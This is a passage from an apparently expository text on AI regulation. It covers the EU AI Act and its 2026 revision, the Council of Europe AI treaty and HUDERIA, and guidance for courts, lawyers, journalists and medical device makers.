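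Under the Act's product-safety model, providers must test for bias and keep records before their systems reject anyone. Equality bodies and data protection authorities can obtain those records where their work requires it. The case for this model is that lawsuits alone are a weak safeguard. People often do not know that a program played a part in their rejection, and they can rarely prove bias without seeing the data. Lawsuits also come after the harm. Equality law and data protection law continue to apply, so the provider's own assessment does not settle whether its system discriminates.

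This defence is convincing if the records are good and the authorities use them. It is weaker if providers produce standard documents that nobody reads, which self-assessment makes more likely. The drafters seem to have shared some of the critics' doubts, since Article 41 lets the Commission step in when standards neglect fundamental rights. The objection is much stronger for hiring and credit than for lifts and machines, where the main danger is injury. The requirements for Annex III systems do not apply yet, so there is no evidence of how well the model protects rights in practice.

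### Which of these provisions changed in 2026

The July 2026 revision altered several of the connecting provisions. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows these changes:

- *Article 2(2)* now applies a few more articles to Section B products, including a new Article 60a. The core requirements for high-risk systems still do not apply to them directly.
- *Article 2(13)* is new and contains the Commission's power to recognise rules in Section A laws as equivalent.
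- *Articles 3(14) and 6* define safety components more narrowly. Software that only shortens waiting times for a lift does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone. The door camera still does.
- *Article 40(2)* now tells the Commission to request standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and the Annex I laws together. Osborne Clarke finds it unclear whether the new wording replaces the whole paragraph or only its first part.
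- *Article 43(3)* now states that a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component, if the product law does not require one. Notified bodies under Section A laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The European Union amended the civil aviation and machinery regulations in the same act. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. The clauses that let manufacturers combine their risk management, technical files and quality systems kept their 2024 wording.

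## The Council of Europe treaty and its expert committees, 2019 to 2026

The EU fitted the AI Act around existing sector laws. The Council of Europe instead planned to write a general treaty first and texts for particular sectors afterwards, much as it had for data protection with Convention 108. By late 2026 it had adopted recommendations on equality and education, but the treaty was not yet in force.

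### One treaty, with sector texts to follow

In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers set up a temporary committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee's December 2020 study described the advantages of a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join a general text, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

A second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), began work in 2022. Its mandate, which Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reproduces, allowed for a binding instrument "of a transversal character" with general principles. It also permitted, but did not require, "additional binding or non-binding instruments" on AI in specific sectors. The ministers also instructed the CAI to give the Council of Europe's other committees guidance that matched the general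 text.

The 46 member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe. The drafters took earlier soft law into account, according to the explanatory report, which datenrecht.ch reproduces. This included the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Council of Europe's own 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

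### What the treaty requires of states

The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) contains the text that negotiators agreed in March 2024. The ministers adopted the provisions discussed here without changing their substance.

Article 1(2) requires each party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", which it should grade by the severity and probability of harm. These measures can be specific or horizontal, so a state could comply by passing one AI law, by amending its hospital and banking laws, or by keeping laws it already has. "Other measures" could include non-binding sector guidance, but a government that relied on guidance alone would struggle to show it was dealing with serious risks.

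Under Article 3, a state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks, and it must declare which it has chosen. If a public hospital used AI to sort emergency patients, the whole treaty would apply. Whether the treaty's principles and duties applied to a private bank's mortgage program would depend on the state's declaration. According to the Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the principles and duties to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to their national security interests.

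Article 16, the main rule on risk, requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should take account of each system's context and intended use, continue throughout its life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they should also require testing before first use and consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. States must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the article does not require them to ban anything, and it does not list high-risk uses. Because the measures depend on context, sector guidance is an obvious place to work out what the article means for a school or a hospital.

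The preamble recognises that "further instruments" may supplement the treaty on specific issues. Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, whose members can consider additions and amendments to the treaty and recommend how to interpret it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining. The conference could give sector guidance an official link to the treaty, for instance by recommending that parties interpret Article 16 in line with a text on health care. But the conference cannot exist until the treaty is in force.

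Article 27 of the adopted text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), lets parties keep applying other agreements on the same subjects between themselves if this is consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. EU member states that join must apply EU rules in their relations with each other, on a similar condition. This gives EU law priority within the EU, but it does not make compliance with the AI Act automatically count as compliance with the treaty.

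### One ratification out of the five needed

Some websites give the wrong status for the treaty. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrote that countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. But in October 2026 the Treaty Database listed the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and did not list France. The only ratification by then was the EU's, on 15 May 2026.

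At least three of the five ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states, and the treaty takes effect about three months after these are in place. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. EU member states are not expected to ratify separately, because the EU has decided that only the EU itself should become a party. The three must therefore come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, of which 15 had signed by October 2026. At an April 2026 meeting, representatives of Moldova, Canada and Israel reported efforts to speed up ratification.

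### HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing risk

Article 16 requires states to have risks assessed but does not prescribe a method. In November 2024 the CAI adopted one, called HUDERIA, for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An imaginary school authority that wants software to predict which pupils will drop out could apply it in four stages:

1. *Context-based risk analysis.* The authority records what the software does, whose data it uses and what teachers will do with the predictions. It then considers whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem and how thorough the rest of the assessment needs to be.
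2. *Stakeholder engagement.* It asks pupils, parents and teachers what could go wrong. They may know, for example, that many absences in one district are due to an unreliable bus.
3. *Risk and impact assessment.* It judges how serious each possible harm is, how many people it could affect, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it. One such harm is that teachers expect less of a pupil whom the software has flagged.
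4. *Mitigation plan.* It decides how to reduce the risks, who is responsible and how families can complain. It repeats the assessment if the software or its use changes.

HUDERIA is soft law, so states can use it, adapt it or choose another method, as long as they meet their duties under the treaty. Following HUDERIA does not create a presumption of conformity, so a software company gains less from it than from a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

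The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over from the CAI in January 2026. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) instructs it to add five components to this "non-legally binding guidance". One component on risk analysis with stakeholder engagement and another on who is responsible for what in an AI project are due by the end of 2026. Procurement guidelines, document templates and a report on interoperability clauses are due a year later.

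The procurement guidelines may matter most. If public authorities required a HUDERIA assessment in their contracts, as the NIH required its grant recipients to follow its guidelines, suppliers would have to cooperate or lose the sale.

There is little evidence so far of how much anyone uses HUDERIA. The Council of Europe's *Projet de rapport de réunion* (2026), the draft report of CDNET's first meeting, records that 34 organisations gained observer status and that several of them said they used HUDERIA or drew on it. These organisations were applying to join the committee, so they had a reason to praise its work. CDNET plans an online platform for collecting actual cases by June 2027, which should provide better evidence.

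### Which committee covers which sector

Most of the Council of Europe's sector guidance comes from committees of national officials. Some committees publish reports and guides themselves. For a more formal text, they prepare a draft recommendation, which the Committee of Ministers adopts. The organisation's overview of its AI work and its 2026 documents show the following division of labour:

| Field | Committee | Work on AI |
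|---|---|---|
| Health | Steering Committee for Human Rights in the fields of Biomedicine and Health | A report on AI and the doctor–patient relationship, and planned HUDERIA training for health with CDNET and the OECD |
| Media | Steering Committee on Media and Information Society | Guidance on AI in the media, including journalism |
| Equality | Gender Equality Commission, with the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion | The March 2026 recommendation on equality and AI |
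| Public administration | European Committee on Democracy and Governance | Guidance on AI and automated decisions in the public sector |
| Education | Steering Committee for Education | The September 2026 recommendation on AI literacy |

Other committees deal with children's rights, criminal law, culture and data protection. With so many committees writing texts, the texts could easily contradict each other. CDNET is responsible for coordinating the committees, and in April 2026 it appointed representatives to several of them, including those for education, media and children's rights. However, its inventory of all the committees' AI work is not due until the end of 2027, and some of them will have finished their texts by then.

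The recommendations and the treaty also apply to different states. The recommendations are addressed to all 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Turkey and Serbia, which have not signed the treaty. Canada, Japan and the United States have signed the treaty but are not members, so the recommendations are not addressed to them. If they ratify the treaty, they could agree on sector guidance with the other parties through the Conference of the Parties.

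### The education recommendation beside the treaty

In September 2026, the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on AI literacy, CM/Rec(2026)12, at a meeting in Monaco. The education committee had approved the draft in March and hoped it would be adopted in June, as the Council of Europe's *The Steering Committee for Education (CDEDU) approves a landmark framework* (2026) reports. The Council of Europe says the recommendation "gives concrete effect to Article 20" of the AI treaty.

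Article 20 is a single sentence. States must encourage and promote "adequate" digital literacy and skills for all segments of the population, including expert skills for the people who assess and reduce AI risks. An education minister could not design a curriculum from this. The recommendation contains much more detail, which the official summary, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026), sets out:

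| Question | Treaty | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should people learn? | "Adequate" digital literacy and skills | The human, technological and practical sides of AI, with 22 guiding principles |
| Who needs special training? | People who assess and reduce AI risks | Teachers above all, but also public officials and other professionals |
| What should governments do? | Encourage and promote literacy | Review laws, policies and curricula, involve stakeholders, and offer training |
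| What is AI? | A machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs | Systems that combine software and data with people, institutions and social practices |
| When do governments take stock? | In a report within two years of joining, then periodically | In a review within five years of adoption |

In the recommendation, the governments fill in Article 20 by stressing AI's effects on people's rights, relationships and judgment. A country that taught pupils only how to write good chatbot prompts could perhaps claim to satisfy the article, but it would not be following the recommendation.

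Some of the 22 principles correspond to other parts of the treaty. One is that people must be able to contest AI-related decisions and obtain redress, which is also the aim of Article 14. But the recommendation mainly concerns what people should understand about AI, and teaching pupils that decisions should be open to challenge does not give them a right to challenge those decisions.

Confusing the two definitions of AI could cause legal problems. The wide one suits a lesson about AI's place in society, but it would be a poor guide to which systems the treaty covers. Another principle describes AI as "unable to truly think, understand or reason like humans". This claim is disputed and the technology is changing fast, yet some governments may not return to the text for five years.

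The treaty does not yet oblige any government to follow Article 20. Even once it is in force, its effect on schools in the EU will be hard to trace, because the EU is the party but its own treaties leave the content of teaching to member states. The AI Act's article on literacy, in its 2024 text, covered people who operate AI systems for the organisations that provide or use them, not school pupils. Education ministries in France or Poland therefore have more to learn from the recommendation than from the treaty or the AI Act.

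### How the EU's decision affects sector recommendations

The EU approved the treaty on 21 April 2026. Under the final wording of Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the treaty "shall be implemented in the Union exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers meet, is separate from the Council of Europe.

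In the article, "exclusively" applies only to how the EU carries out the treaty, so it does not rule out sector recommendations. The recommendations have a different legal basis, the Council of Europe's own statute, and EU member states receive them as members of that organisation. The recitals also leave the division of powers over future Council of Europe agreements to case-by-case assessment. A ministry can therefore follow the education recommendation without breaching the decision.

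Governments have less freedom when a recommendation concerns the companies that make or use AI. The AI Act generally harmonises the rules for these companies fully, so EU member states usually cannot add stricter ones on the same points. This problem came up while the March 2026 recommendation on equality was being drafted.

In September 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) set conditions for the EU's support. The recommendation should not propose measures for AI providers and deployers that went beyond the AI Act, and its list of sensitive sectors should not go beyond the Act's high-risk areas unless it treated the additional sectors more flexibly, for instance by only recommending monitoring. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), the member states would accept an October draft as long as nobody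 added measures inconsistent with the AI Act or exceeding its obligations.

The EU justified its involvement by arguing that the recommendation could have legal effects even though it was non-binding. Under the AI Act, those who write harmonised standards are to take account of international standards, and the Commission thought the recommendation might become one of the benchmarks for judging their work. Hungary rejected this argument in a statement that the Council of the European Union published with the decision. It pointed out that the Act does not require anyone to apply particular Council of Europe recommendations. It also doubted that a text could decisively influence EU legislation if it was not allowed to go beyond that legislation.

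Hungary was probably right that such a text would rarely lead to new legislation. But guidance can influence a law without adding duties to it. A committee deciding which data are "sufficiently representative" under the AI Act could draw on the recommendation's account of discrimination, and providers who followed the resulting standard would indirectly follow the recommendation too.

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) largely fits the EU's conditions. Under the recommendation, states may need to take measures in sectors such as education, employment, health care and banking, while in media, sport and culture they should monitor the effects and act where appropriate. Governments should "encourage" companies to promote equality, but the text does not call for a general duty on companies to do so. Its recommendations to states themselves go beyond the AI Act. For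 example, it encourages them to provide free legal aid to victims of AI discrimination and recommends that they consider rules that shift the burden of proof. The preamble warns that a system can comply with AI law and still discriminate.

EU member states hold 27 of the 46 votes in the Committee of Ministers, so their common position also affects guidance for countries such as Ukraine and the United Kingdom, where the AI Act is not national law. The common position makes the recommendations less likely to conflict with the Act, but countries outside the EU may get weaker advice than their own laws would allow.

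The EU also wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. If the 20 other signatories all joined with one vote each, the EU would have 27 of 47 votes. How much influence this majority would give the EU depends on voting rules that the parties have not yet agreed on. If the EU cannot get 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that the member states join the treaty as well.

### Are the duties too vague?

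Critics argue that the treaty leaves so much to governments that it may change little. Many of its duties contain phrases such as "as appropriate" or "seek to ensure". Early drafts were more specific, covering private companies directly and giving people rights to human review and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. The negotiators removed these provisions in July 2023. The final text only commits states to "seek to ensure", where appropriate, that people are notified when they are dealing with an AI system.

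The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, shared some of these concerns. Digital Watch reports that in April 2024 the Assembly welcomed the treaty but objected that it did not cover private companies to the same extent as public bodies. The Assembly also thought the text could have been clearer that governments must tell citizens when they use AI in procedures that lead to binding legal decisions.

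Defenders reply that the detail was always meant to follow. A treaty with a fixed list of dangerous uses would soon be out of date, and fewer states might have signed it. The Council of Europe has started to supply the detail in HUDERIA and the recommendations on equality and AI literacy. Convention 108 is an encouraging precedent, because its sector recommendations did influence national laws.

This reply is convincing for education, where governments need advice more than legal compulsion. It is weaker for the rights that the negotiators removed, because a recommendation that states provide human oversight does not give a rejected job applicant a right to it. The Schengen agreement gave the police recommendation legal force, but no similar agreement does this for the AI texts.

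The vagueness also matters less in the EU, where the AI Act contains far more detailed duties than the treaty. In a country without such a law, people's protection from a private company's AI would depend mainly on the choice their government made under Article 3 and on how seriously it took the guidance.

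## Courts, lawyers and journalists, 2018 to 2026: guidance from professional bodies

A ministry that ignores the Council of Europe's recommendation on AI literacy faces no penalty. Lawyers who ignore their profession's guidance risk more, because courts and bar authorities can punish them for breaching the duties it explains. Journalists mainly risk a public reprimand and losing their readers' trust. Judges answer to disciplinary bodies too, but their independence limits how far anyone can tell them how to work. The AI Act strictly regulates some court software but largely leaves lawyers' software alone, and it exempts publishers from labelling AI text if people have checked it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

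### A charter written before courts used much AI

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) is a Council of Europe body, not an EU one, that helps member states improve their courts. When it adopted its AI charter in December 2018, judges did not seem to be using predictive software in their daily work. Two French appeal courts, in Douai and Rennes, had tried one program for three months in 2017.

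CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) contains five principles. AI tools should respect fundamental rights, avoid discrimination, use certified data in a secure environment, be open to outside audits, and leave their users in control. Under the principle of user control, people involved in a lawsuit must receive clear notice if AI has processed their case, and they have the right to object so that a court hears the case directly. Judges must remain free to depart from an AI tool's result.

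CEPEJ asked public bodies and companies to regularly review how they applied the principles, explain any gaps and plan how to close them. This resembles the comply-or-explain rule for bank supervisors, but no authority has to collect or publish the explanations. In 2023 CEPEJ added a tool for assessing software against the charter.

### Which court software the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act's Annex III lists systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. According to Recital 61, the category also includes similar systems for arbitrators and other dispute resolution bodies if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

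In May 2026 officials set out how they read such categories in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page on the Commission's help site, gives examples for courts, including these:

| Court software | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or orders for payment | High-risk | It helps the judge apply the law and strongly influences the decision |
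| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk | It helps with the judge's core task |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt | It performs a narrow, preparatory task |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | Exempt | It polishes work that a person has completed |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the category | It does not analyse facts or law |
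| Assigns cases by judges' workload and specialisation | Outside the category | It performs an administrative task |

The main test is how directly the software bears on the judge's decision. A program that sorts claims loses its exemption if it also recommends whether the court should admit them, unless it makes only technical checks. Transcription software is outside the category, although the Service Desk acknowledges that transcript errors may affect fundamental rights. An error in a witness's transcribed answer could do more harm than a poor recommendation that the judge ignores.

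The boundaries of the category are not always clear. The Service Desk classifies keyword search as outside it, but classifies a case law database that also writes summaries as inside it but exempt. The difference matters because a provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning.

### Where the charter is broader and where the Act binds

The charter covers any tool that processes court decisions and data, and CEPEJ (2018) also addressed it to private legal technology companies and legal professionals. A company that sells insurers predictions of how judges will rule should therefore follow it, although the company's software is generally outside the Act's justice category because an insurer is not a judicial authority.

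The charter also sets a higher standard than the Act on two points. CEPEJ wanted external, independent experts to certify the tools, whereas the Act lets providers of court software carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The charter includes a right to object, which the Act does not. Under Articles 26 and 86 of the Act, people must be told when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, and they can ask for an explanation of some decisions, but they cannot insist that the judge work without the system.

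Unlike the charter, the Act has legal force. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) tells courts to prepare for December 2027, when the main high-risk duties begin. Courts will then have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. myctrl.tools' *Article 74.8* reproduces the rule on supervision, under which each state must give the task to its data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions. The supervision must not affect judges' independence. A supervisor could therefore act against faulty software but not overturn a judgment that a judge wrote with the software's help.

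Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Council of Europe's CEPEJ describes this more broadly, as a ban on crime prediction systems. Annex III of the Act lists other systems for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk, so police may use them if the systems meet the Act's requirements. CEPEJ's 2018 charter bans neither kind of system, but advises "the greatest reservations" about AI in criminal cases.

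### Generative AI reaches the courts

By 2025 courts were also using generative AI, which was not foreseen when the charter was written. That October CEPEJ surveyed its national contacts in 43 states. Of the 33 that replied, 46% said their courts used generative AI, mostly to summarise documents and help with editing. Three quarters of those courts used standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT.

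CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) followed in December. Under the guidelines, judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions and need not give reasons for departing from them. The parties have the right to know which elements of a decision AI helped to produce. The state should pay for harm that the systems cause, however complex the technology. CEPEJ also wants procedural rules to require parties to disclose their own use of generative AI and to penalise those who do not.

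A pilot project that CEPEJ's guidelines treat as a cautious start may still be high-risk under the AI Act. CEPEJ advises courts to begin with pilots in routine matters, such as orders for payment and small claims, where little is at stake and the evidence is on paper. But the Service Desk classifies software that drafts decisions in these same cases as high-risk, because it comes so close to the decision itself. The two texts do not conflict, since a court can run a small pilot and also meet the Act's requirements.

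CEPEJ also offers the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices as an illustration for countries outside the EU, so a judge in Serbia or the United Kingdom may encounter the content of EU law as non-binding advice.

CEPEJ's advice to use only "interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes" is hard for courts to follow. Read literally, it would rule out the large language models that the guidelines are about, since nobody can yet fully trace how such a model arrives at an answer. Courts are more likely to settle for systems that cite their sources, which CEPEJ also recommends.

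There is little evidence of how this guidance has affected courts. CEPEJ's public database listed 176 digital tools for justice systems by June 2026, 51 of them added in 2025. CEPEJ concludes in its report that countries have no systematic way of measuring what the tools do, and that AI reportedly speeds up legal work but has not been shown to make justice fairer or decisions more accurate. The 2025 additions included 11 tools for anonymising documents and five for transcription or translation. Most tools of these kinds probably fall outside the high-risk category, so the main checks on them are data protection law and CEPEJ's advice.

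### Lawyers: new technology under old duties

A lawyer and a judge can use the same research program under different rules. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used by lawyers from the justice category, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. Professional rules therefore matter more for lawyers than the Act does.

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) published a guide to generative AI in October 2025. The CCBE presents the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty as part of the regulatory background, but its code of conduct already set out lawyers' core duties to keep client information confidential, turn down work they are not competent to do, and never knowingly mislead a court. In France, a joint ethics council of judges and lawyers issued advice in September 2025. DDG's *Generative AI* (2025)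 sums up the advice as using AI for assistance and not for decisions.

The American Bar Association also started from existing duties. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the association's model rules of professional conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form:

- *Competence.* Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do. How carefully they must check its output depends on the tool and the task.
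- *Confidentiality.* They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
- *Candour.* They must check the citations and arguments they put before a court, and correct any false statement they have made.
- *Fees.* A lawyer who charges by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing a program may bill for those minutes and for reviewing the result, but not for the hours the work used to take.

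The American Bar Association's opinion adds detail to duties that lawyers already had. The association cannot discipline anyone for ignoring it, because that power belongs to state courts and bar authorities. Those bodies can, however, use the opinion to decide what competence requires of a lawyer who uses a chatbot.

### What happened to lawyers who cited invented cases

Language models sometimes produce convincing references to judgments that do not exist. In *Mata v Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. His main objection was that the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He acted under a binding rule about court filings, more than a year before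 Formal Opinion 512 appeared.

Courts later went further. In June 2025 the High Court in London heard two cases together, and in one of them 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face proceedings for contempt of court. The judges noted that guidance on AI was already available and concluded that it was not enough on its own. A month later a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had failed to deter others.

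These cases show that courts can enforce the duty of candour without any law on AI. They are weaker evidence about whether the guidance works. Invented citations kept appearing after bar associations had warned about them, but nobody knows how many lawyers began checking their references because of the warnings.

Courts also punish false citations because they are the easiest breach to find. An opposing lawyer can check a citation in minutes, but a client may never learn that their secrets went into a public chatbot. Lawyers may therefore breach confidentiality more often than sanctions records show.

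### Journalists: when AI text needs a label

The Council of Europe's non-binding *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* (2023) start from freedom of expression and the role of journalism in informing the public. They cover a newsroom's choices in order, from whether to use AI to how to buy a system and fit it into editorial work. They also address technology companies, online platforms and governments.

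Article 50(4) of the AI Act is binding and has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text was AI-generated or manipulated. The duty does not apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

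The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. The Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the other language versions were ready. Publishers therefore had an official explanation before the duty began, although the guidelines did not yet formally apply. The translations were online by 5 November.

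A local newspaper might use AI to summarise a reporter's article about a town council's decision. The European Commission (2026) gives almost this example, and treats the summary as text that needs a label unless the newspaper meets both conditions for the exemption:

1. *Review or control.* Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the summary, or an editor with the power to change or reject it must do so. Either way, this includes checking the facts. Correcting the grammar, giving quick approval or having another AI system review the text does not count.
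2. *Responsibility.* A person or organisation, such as the publishing company, must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Its identity and contact details should be easy to find.

If the newspaper then lets AI rewrite the approved summary in substance, it loses the exemption.

### How the exemption gives press standards legal weight

The Commission allows publishers to rely on professional standards, and media companies on their existing editorial processes, to show that they meet the two conditions. If a press code requires reporters to confirm a serious allegation with a second source, an editor who can show that the newsroom did this for an AI-assisted article has good evidence of real review. Without such evidence, the publisher of an unlabelled article could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small firms, whichever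 is lower).

This comes close to recognising press codes as equivalent, but the Act itself does not mention them, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission also rejects "the mere existence of an editorial policy" as proof of review, so the publisher has to follow its standards for the text in question.

The arrangement benefits press freedom because a public authority that accepts the profession's own standards has less need to define good editing itself, and defining it would give the authority influence over newsrooms. But readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled article had a careful editor, no editor, or no AI involvement. They depend on an authority to investigate or on someone who suspects a problem to complain.

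The exemption also applies outside the press. A listed company can publish an AI-generated sustainability report without a label if its compliance staff have reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. It has no press code to rely on, so it may prefer the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reported that the code was open for signature. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reported that the Commission and the European AI Board had since recognised the code as a way to show compliance. Firms that do not sign must prove compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

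Even after editorial review, a newspaper must label deepfakes, which are realistic AI images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. Clearly satirical or artistic works may carry a less intrusive notice, but the Commission does not extend this to news reporting.

### Press codes that ask for more than the law

Professional bodies disagree about whether readers should be told when AI helped with a text that an editor has checked. The German Press Council's code makes publishers responsible for all editorial content, including AI-generated content, but does not generally require a label on AI-assisted text. This is close to Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which does not require disclosure for AI-generated text that has been reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

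Italy's journalists adopted a stricter rule. The code of conduct that their professional order applied from June 2025 requires them to disclose when they use AI to produce text, images or sound, and to specify what it contributed. They must disclose this use even after a thorough review. They must also keep control of the work and verify their sources.

Supporters of the stricter disclosure rule can argue that trust in journalism depends on readers knowing how reporters work, and that publishers will be tempted to count a quick glance as a review. Opponents can reply that a label tells readers little about whether an article is accurate, and may make a carefully checked article look less reliable than a careless one written without AI. The case for disclosure is stronger when AI wrote most of the article than when it only suggested a headline.

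An Italian newspaper can follow both the EU AI Act and the professional order's rules, because the Act exempts reviewed text from labelling but does not forbid a label. If the newspaper omits the label, the market surveillance authority may have no reason to act, but the journalist may still have to answer to the order.

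## Medical devices, 2019 to 2026: joint guidance on two overlapping laws

In June 2025, the officials responsible for medical device law and those responsible for the AI Act published guidance together, whereas press councils and bar associations wrote their advice on AI without the authorities that enforce the Act. By June 2025, manufacturers were already selling diagnostic software based on machine learning, and regulators outside the EU had spent six years working out how to approve it.

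### What regulators had agreed before the AI Act

In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper about software updates. Regulators normally approve a device in a fixed form, but manufacturers can improve a machine learning model by training it on new data, and approving every update separately would take too long. The FDA suggested that manufacturers describe in advance which changes they expected to make and how they would test them. If the agency accepted the plan, they could make those changes without applying again. The paper was not binding, but Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022.

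In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British device regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles for good machine learning practice. Under these principles, developers should, for example, keep their training data separate from their test data and measure how well the doctor and the software perform together, not just the software. The principles set no figures. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which the EU belongs, adopted its own version in January 2025.

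The World Health Organization issued broader, less technical guidance. In June 2021 it set out six ethical principles, including autonomy, transparency and equity, for uses of AI such as diagnosis, drug development and disease surveillance. In October 2023 it added advice for regulators on topics such as documentation, clinical validation and data quality.

Manufacturers did not have to report whether they followed any of these texts, so it is hard to say how much the texts changed their products. The texts' influence on later guidance is easier to trace.

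### Who wrote the joint guidance

EU device law consists mainly of two 2017 regulations, one on medical devices and one on laboratory tests. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains in 36 questions and answers how manufacturers can comply with these regulations and the AI Act together. The AI Board, which the AI Act created, endorsed the same text under the number AIB 2025-1. Both bodies have representatives from every member state, and the European Commission chairs the Coordination Group.

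The two groups say both laws should apply because device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

Their guidance is not binding, and the groups state that it does not represent the Commission's official position. Any guidelines that the Commission adopts under the AI Act take precedence over it. Authorities do not have to comply with it or explain why they do not, whereas bank supervisors must do so with the EBA's guidelines. Manufacturers still have good reason to follow it, because it comes from the national authorities that supervise them.

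### When AI in a device is high-risk

The groups apply the two-part test in Article 6(1) of the AI Act: the AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law must require a notified body to assess the device. Their table of device classes gives these results:

| Type of device | Notified body involved? | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, the lowest risk class | No | No |
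| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Listed products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses | Usually | Usually |
| Laboratory tests in class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| Laboratory tests in class A, sterile, and in classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes for its own use, under set conditions | No | No |

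Most medical AI is high-risk because it is in class IIa or higher, or in class B or higher for laboratory tests. Being classified as high-risk does not move a device into a higher class under device law.

The test produces odd results because it depends on a procedure rather than on what the AI does. For a sterile class I device, the notified body examines only the sterility, yet any AI that meets the first part of the test is high-risk. A hospital that builds its own tumour detector avoids the high-risk duties, although its software could harm patients in the same way as a commercial product. The groups recognised the risks of in-house AI and promised further guidance.

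### One device under both laws

An imaginary company sells software that marks suspected lung tumours on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. Device law puts diagnostic software in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and in class III if such a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed tumour can kill, but the radiologist also looks at the image, so the company and its notified body might disagree about the class. The AI Act treats the software as high-risk whichever of the three classes it falls in.

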